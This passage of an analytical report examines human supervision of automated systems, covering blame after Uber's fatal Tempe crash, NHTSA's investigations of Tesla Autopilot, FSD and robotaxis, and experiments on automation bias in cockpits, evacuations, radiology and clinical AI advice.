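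### Who took the blame

The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which had previously worked with Uber, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter, so it is unclear whether she considered Uber blameless or only thought the law did not cover its conduct. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

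Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was inevitable.

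The company's absence from the criminal case fits an argument that predates the crash. Elish posted a first version of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg died. The paper examined responsibility in well-known accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the definition quoted by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. An Observer column, Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, later applied the idea to Uber's safety driver and compared her position with that of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

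The comparison is only partly right. The idea describes people who had limited control over what the system did, and Vasquez could have stopped the car by braking. She also broke a rule that existed to prevent this kind of crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. But she would have had at least two seconds to respond if she had been watching.

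Elish's argument is stronger for the decisions made before those seconds. Uber, not Vasquez, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, programmed the one-second delay and decided that she would work without a partner. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and it was predictable that some of them would look away. Vasquez's lawyer was right about that, though it does not excuse what she did.

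The accident-analysis website Visual Expert similarly criticizes the investigators, accusing the NTSB of contradicting itself by showing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, because an individual lapse can cause a crash even when such lapses are common. The wording still matters. Although the NTSB does not assign legal blame, Newsday's report of the plea repeated its ranking, giving Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the main cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. An account that began with Uber's removal of the backups would have fitted the same evidence and been more useful to other companies in deciding what to fix.

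### What Uber changed, and what other companies had to do

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which concerned Vasquez. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks. It asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads and to check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require applications explaining how companies would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review them before granting permits. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same.

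Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Shorter shifts are sensible but wouldn't have prevented this crash, because Vasquez had been on the road for less than 40 minutes and investigators found no sign of fatigue.

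The software changes did more to reduce dependence on the operator. Uber's engineers moved their radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority, so the factory emergency braking could stay on. Within nine months, they had solved the problems that had justified switching it off. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. The new software kept an object's movement history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

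Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. Uber's engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, which weakens this evidence. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had tested only at speeds up to 25 mph.

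Uber expected to take until about 2024 to complete its safety management system. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), so Uber did not complete the system itself.

Test-driver practice changed unevenly elsewhere. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 mph, it called for either a second person in the front of the car or a single operator with enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in the state had permits and used two people. California already required permits, specialised training and an operator who actively monitored the car. It also made companies report how often the automated system disengaged. Critics including Koopman thought this could encourage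 companies to set a higher threshold for disengaging and so take more risks.

Arizona did not change its requirements for tests with an operator on board. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could still have tested there as Uber had, with one person in the car and no plan for keeping that person attentive.

At that time, Waymo was the only company with a California permit to test without anyone in the car, and it had not yet started. It now runs its whole robotaxi service that way, which removes the risk of an inattentive safety driver but means no one can brake immediately. Other carmakers keep a person behind the wheel but rely on their customers to supervise the software, without a test driver's training or a colleague in the next seat.

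## Tesla's driver assistance: millions of customers as supervisors

Tesla sells two systems that drive a car while its owner supervises. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, also turns at junctions, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classes both as Level 2, or partial automation. The driver must always watch the road, take over when necessary and is responsible for any traffic violation. NHTSA estimated in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that about 2.9 million Teslas have had FSD.

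Many owners supervise their cars in this way every day for years, and no employer checks whether they are still watching.

### How the car checks the driver

The older check uses a sensor to measure the slight turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it registers none for a while, the car shows a message, then sounds a chime, and eventually slows down and disables Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

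The steering wheel sensor measures force, which is a poor substitute for attention. A driver reading a phone can avoid a warning by nudging the wheel now and then, while a driver who is watching the road may get one for holding the wheel too lightly. InsideEVs, a website about electric cars, reports that owners of older Teslas could defeat the sensor by jamming an orange or a ball into the wheel, a trick that Tesla addressed in later models.

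Newer cars also have a camera above the mirror that tracks the driver's head and eyes. In 2024 Tesla made this camera the main check on driver attention in FSD and kept the wheel sensor for times when the camera can't see the driver clearly. The camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone, but it can't tell whether a driver who faces the road has noticed a stopped truck ahead.

Tesla's own messages have sometimes worked against these checks. When a customer asked whether the latest version let him text while driving, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists this reply among 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. The list also includes a video Musk posted of a driver making espresso with FSD on, leaning back out of reach of the wheel and saying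 he could probably take a nap.

### What Tesla learns from its customers' cars

At an investor event in 2019, Tesla's engineers described how they use customers' cars to develop driver-assistance software. The cars upload short recordings of situations the engineers want to study, such as a driver suddenly taking over. The engineers use these recordings to train new software, which can run in the background of customers' cars without controlling them. Tesla then releases the software to small groups of drivers before releasing it to everyone else.

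Customers therefore do part of the testing. In October 2021, a new FSD version made some cars brake for hazards that weren't there. Tesla returned the cars to the previous version within about a day and later recalled 11,704 of them. Musk said that Tesla had a public beta because it could not test every combination of hardware and conditions itself. Tesla dealt with this regression far faster than Waymo dealt with its school bus fault, but false braking is easy to notice because the driver who reports it feels it happen.

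In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla said its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That rate implies about 206 million miles a day, but safe reactions to rare events don't follow from mileage alone. Tesla also has to recognise the rare event in its data, train the software to respond correctly and check that the new version does.

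NHTSA found that Tesla did not know of every crash involving Autopilot, even among severe ones (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla also receives data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA also reports that Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which may have led it to report too few. Tesla began work on one relevant software update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but seven months is a long delay for a company that is supposed to learn continuously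 from its cars.

Tesla has corrected some faults. After several FSD cars ran the same red light in Joppa, Maryland, the company acted to fix the problem at that junction. NHTSA (2026) closed an inquiry into sudden braking after incident reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026. The electric-car website Electrek reported that the agency also closed an inquiry into Smart Summon, which moves a parked car at its owner's request, after six software updates. The agency also cited a low risk to people in both cases, so they are weaker evidence that Tesla can find its most dangerous faults.

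### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The first widely known Autopilot death was in May 2016, when a Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. NHTSA found that the driver had done nothing to avoid the collision, and it closed the investigation without finding a defect. In July 2023 a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, and NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

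By then the agency was reviewing a large number of cases. It examined 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, explains that NHTSA set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

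- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on, and the car left the road.

NHTSA looked more closely at 143 of the frontal crashes. For 109 of these, it had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

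| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 58 metres if the driver takes two seconds to react, then about 60 more to stop under hard braking. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers that combined distance in about four seconds, so five would usually have been enough.

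In 135 incidents with data on the drivers' responses, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

A supervisor has less time than a driver to react to a visible hazard. A driver who sees a stopped truck brakes, but a supervisor expects the car to brake, as it has many times before, and may not realise that it won't until the usual moment for braking has passed. If the truck is then three seconds away, a car travelling at 65 miles an hour can't stop in time, though braking would still reduce the force of the impact.

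The most damaging finding for Tesla was that the drivers crashed while meeting its attention requirements. The steering-wheel check worked as designed but did not keep them watching the road.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design discouraged the small corrections that keep a driver involved. It may also help explain the 111 accidental switch-offs. In 43 of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

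These figures show what failed when crashes happened, but not how often Autopilot drivers look away or how many crashes they prevent by taking over, because a successful intervention leaves no crash for NHTSA to review.

### A recall that added warnings

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it issued a software update as the remedy. According to the recall text quoted by Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, the update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

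In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether this was adequate. There were three main reasons for doubt:

- At least 20 updated cars had crashed, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported.
- When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between old and new software in when the warnings began.
- Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

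The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in its three groups in the 13 months from August 2022 to August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with about five a month in the roughly four months after the recall. The drop could reflect a large improvement, but the agency may have screened the two sets differently and had less time to collect the later reports, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove on Autopilot in either period. The covered-camera test is stronger evidence because it compares the same warning under controlled conditions.

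According to the January 2026 report in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%. No recall that required a garage visit would come close to that rate. The figure covers only whether the software is installed. NHTSA is using the query to examine whether the software makes drivers pay attention, and does not appear to have announced a result as of December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query began.

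### What a Florida jury decided

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, placing most of the blame on the driver. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million to punish Tesla. By contrast, only Uber's safety driver faced criminal charges for the death in Tempe, although a criminal case has a much higher standard of proof.

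Tesla's best argument is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's ability to brake for obstacles. The company also argued that the verdict would "chill innovation" and harm road safety, according to Fortune (2025). A carmaker that expects to pay whenever a driver behaves recklessly may leave out a feature that would help careful drivers. But a carmaker can easily foresee that a driver might reach for a dropped phone, and a system that requires constant supervision ought to allow for it.

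Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla and objecting, among other things, to any duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify the $200 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

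### When the driver gets too little warning

NHTSA's investigations of FSD raise a different problem from the one it found with Autopilot, because some drivers using FSD may have been watching and still had little chance to act.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations. It started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The most common violations were driving through a red light and moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Some cars apparently stopped at the light, then set off while it was still red.

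Suppose a car pulls away from the stop line at a red light, accelerating at a gentle 2 m/s², and its driver needs two seconds to notice and brake. The car will have moved about four metres and will need another metre to stop, so it probably won't reach the crossing traffic. If the driver looks down for two seconds longer, the car will be 16 metres past the line, in the middle of the junction. Many people feel safest looking at a phone when they are stopped at a red light.

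In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This is the right test of a system that depends on supervision. If attentive drivers often could not have intervened, stricter eye monitoring won't help, and Tesla will have to change how the car drives or how early it shows its next move. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October. The investigation does not appear to have closed.

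The other main investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view is poor. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

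Drivers can't allow for the system's degraded vision if they don't know about it. In 2024 Tesla changed its warning of degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a driver who is looking away from the screen will miss a silent alert. NHTSA raised this investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the stage before it can press for a recall, and in July it asked Tesla to explain the change to the warning.

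On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, reportedly with driver assistance in use. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal, the most in any month so far. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more fatal crashes in later filings and questioned how much the public can learn from records so heavily redacted. More cars now drive with FSD, so a record count doesn't by itself mean each mile has become more dangerous.

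### From a monitor on board to nobody on board

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each ride from the front passenger seat. The employee could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or brake pedal. On freeway trips and in the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sat behind the wheel.

A monitor in the passenger seat offers weaker protection than a safety driver. Stopping helps if the car is creeping towards a reversing truck, but not if it has drifted into the path of oncoming traffic and needs to steer away. The monitor also has to trust the software to carry out the order to stop. Paid monitors may well be more attentive than customers, since watching is their whole job, although Uber's experience shows that pay doesn't guarantee attention.

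Tesla began removing the monitors in early 2026. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be driving without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In July the company had claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026).

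Even if that claim is accurate, 380,000 miles is too short to show much. Waymo's researchers estimate that human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, people would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and about one time in four they would have none. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

The fleet has grown since then. In October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, and the agency put the number of vehicles covered at about 1,000 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

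On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody on board can take over in the usual way. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, but its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle, not driver attention. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some of those standards don't apply. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the vehicle's first two months. Four happened at about 5 miles an hour or less while the car was driverless, and the two that injured people happened at higher speeds in trials with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri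 İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

### Do supervised Teslas crash less?

Tesla answers all these investigations by saying that FSD with an attentive driver is safer than a driver alone. The company says that cars using FSD have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, disputes that figure.

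Part of the difference comes from where people use the system. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they still make up 58% of FSD miles, by Motorhead's reading of Tesla's reports. Suppose drivers have one airbag crash per million miles in the city and one per five million on the highway. If FSD had no effect on crashes, cars using it would have 0.54 crashes per million miles, while a comparison group that did 30% of its driving on highways would have 0.76. The FSD cars would have about 30% fewer crashes per mile only because they drove more on highways.

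In this example, the mix of roads explains only a small part of the ninefold gap. But Teslas are also newer than the average American car, have automatic emergency braking whether or not FSD is on, and have owners who differ from other drivers in age and income. Tesla's own figures have long shown that its cars crash less than average even when people drive them by hand. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as human driving.

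A fair comparison would use the same car model on the same roads in similar weather, with FSD on and off. Tesla has the data to make this comparison. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation from Nissan and BMW prevented crashes that ordinary emergency braking would not. FSD does much more than those systems, so the result may not apply to it.

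Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse, with crashes rising faster than miles. From January to September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 airbag crashes off the highway, 186% more than a year earlier, and 536 on highways, 160% more. But city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, which would push the crash rate up even if the software had not changed. Differences in the type of road had earlier helped FSD look better.

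Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and driver together. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of them, leaving one crash every 10 million miles. If Tesla then improves the software to one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, but drivers trust it too much and catch only 99% of the errors, the crash rate stays the same.

### Would better monitoring solve over-trust?

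In March 2024 the IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards meant to keep drivers watching the road, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. To be rated good, a system had to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, slow the car if the driver did not respond, and let the driver share the steering. Of 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The IIHS had tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall, so the ratings don't show whether the recall helped.

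Carmakers have room to improve, but the ratings are based on design, not crashes. Studies of drivers give a better idea of what monitoring can achieve.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues at MIT, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when owners switched Autopilot off on the highway. Drivers looked away from the road more, and for longer, before taking over than afterwards. This may be partly because people take over when something ahead needs their attention. But habits also change with use. In a month-long trial by the IIHS and MIT, drivers of a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving at the end as at the beginning.

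Attention reminders change how people behave. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS (2024) lent a Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used Autopilot. Together they drove about 12,000 miles with it on and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and over the weeks they let fewer warnings escalate. But they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the warnings. They had learned how long the system would wait and what response it required. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 14 drivers, but one would expect this behavior from people who each receive hundreds of reminders and hardly ever see a crash.

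That car monitored the driver's attention mainly through the steering wheel, where a nudge could pass for attention. A camera is harder to fool that way and could probably have helped in many of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. In 19 of them the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more, long enough for the car to detect that the driver was looking down and sound an alarm while there was still time to brake. A camera could have done little for the eight drivers who had less than two seconds to see the hazard.

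But a camera does not seem to stop people from trusting the car too much. In 2022 the IIHS surveyed regular users of three systems. General Motors' Super Cruise already tracked the driver's eyes, yet 53% of its users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. General Motors advertises Super Cruise as hands-free, which may explain its users' confidence better than the camera does.

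On a test track in Sweden, Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to react to a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 still crashed while looking at the object because they expected the car to deal with it. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

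Monitoring can therefore correct distraction, which kills people, but it can't make a driver doubt a car that has always braked before. Having the driver and the car share the steering may help more, since a driver who is partly driving has less reason to wait and see what the car will do. Restricting where the system works would help even when the driver's attention fails. NHTSA found that Autosteer would operate on roads with crossing traffic, where Tesla did not recommend using it. The 2023 recall added warnings on those roads instead of switching Autosteer off.

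## Experiments on why people follow machines that are wrong

Crash records show that people failed to correct a machine, but not how well they would have done without it. Experimenters can find out by choosing when the machine fails and having another group do the task without it.

### A faulty computer in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students perform a simplified flying task. The students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in about 67 minutes.

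All the students had the gauges and map, and half also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges and map were always right. The computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka gives the detailed results in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
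|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Followed, of 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct, of the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the comparison shows that the computer made students miss things they would otherwise have seen. There is no such comparison for the wrong instructions, because the group without the computer never received them. But nearly a quarter of the students who did followed all six wrong instructions, even though they could have checked each one by glancing at another part of the screen.

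Over all 100 events, the students with the computer got about five more right than the students without it. The published abstract's statement that the students without the computer did better is true only of the events on which the computer failed. The computer's correct announcements gained students 11.2 correct responses over 88 events, or about 0.13 each, while its failures lost them 6.2 over 12 events, or about 0.52 each. One failure therefore cancelled the benefit of about four correct announcements, and the computer would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough because students would probably have relied less on a computer that failed so often, and because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

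Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights with a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias decision making performance high tech cockpits*, found that pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there, so asking operators whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

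### The robot in the smoke

In 2016, Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech published *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. They asked volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In the main experiment, 13 of the 26 participants watched it enter the wrong room and circle twice before reaching the right one.

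While each volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, whether or not they had seen it fail.

Only 13 people saw the failure, so the study could have missed a minority who would refuse. If a fifth of all people would refuse, a group of 13 would include none of them about one time in 18.

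The team ran smaller trials with 16 more people, in which the robot failed more obviously. In some, a researcher announced that the robot had broken down. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives totals for all 42 volunteers, which imply that 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that some people followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

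Using the back exit was not clearly a mistake, unlike going towards that room. The volunteers had just seen smoke in the hallway they came in through, and a robot built for emergencies might well have been leading them to a safer way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they may also have felt in no real danger, been polite, or thought that the experiment required them to follow.

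Later work confirms that people follow such robots. In a study of 112 people, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning, and 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This result does not show whether they would have followed a robot that had already failed. However, Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's experiment in which the robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

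*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), by some of the same researchers, reports the clearest conflicting result. Participants used their own computers to escape from a virtual building, with 60 seconds to "survive". After a robot had guided them well, 29 of 30 chose it again, compared with only 31 of 60 after it had guided them badly. In a version with a cash bonus instead of a threat to survival, 42 of 60 kept using the robot that had guided them badly, although 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it.

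*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger are more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. A simpler explanation may be that the online volunteers had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, just after a survey about whether they trusted it, while the volunteers in the smoke found the robot already there and pointing. The virtual setting alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, found that people chose much the same exits in virtual reality as in a real building.

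### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide the patient's next step. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

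| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, resisted wrong suggestions best but still misread most of the images that came with one. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that in practice could send a healthy woman for needless tests.

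Junior doctors may also have the most to gain from such tools, which is an argument against keeping the tools away from them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of AI help in spotting collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved most.

The size of the drop is hard to apply to hospitals. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also notes that the AI was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the 40 images. Radiologists might stop using a real product that made that many errors.

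### How large the effect is with current AI

Newer experiments use real AI systems, and their results vary widely. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of these, the pathologist lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the model's error. This is the best recent estimate of how often specialists follow a model's errors, because the model was real, its errors were rare and the pathologists were working in their own field.

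People with less expertise in the task seem easier to mislead. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants were mostly nurses and accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also from 2026, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

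Even so, AI advice can help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model led them to correct nearly five answers for every one it led them to get wrong, which works out to roughly 110 and 23 of the study's 736 pairs of answers.

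### Rejecting advice that is right

The same physicians also ignored some good advice. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the model's answer only 64% of the time.

This may explain some disappointing trials of teams of humans and AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The pilot study of nurses cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on themselves.

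People are also wary of machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, found that participants often doubted whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, even when they agreed with it.

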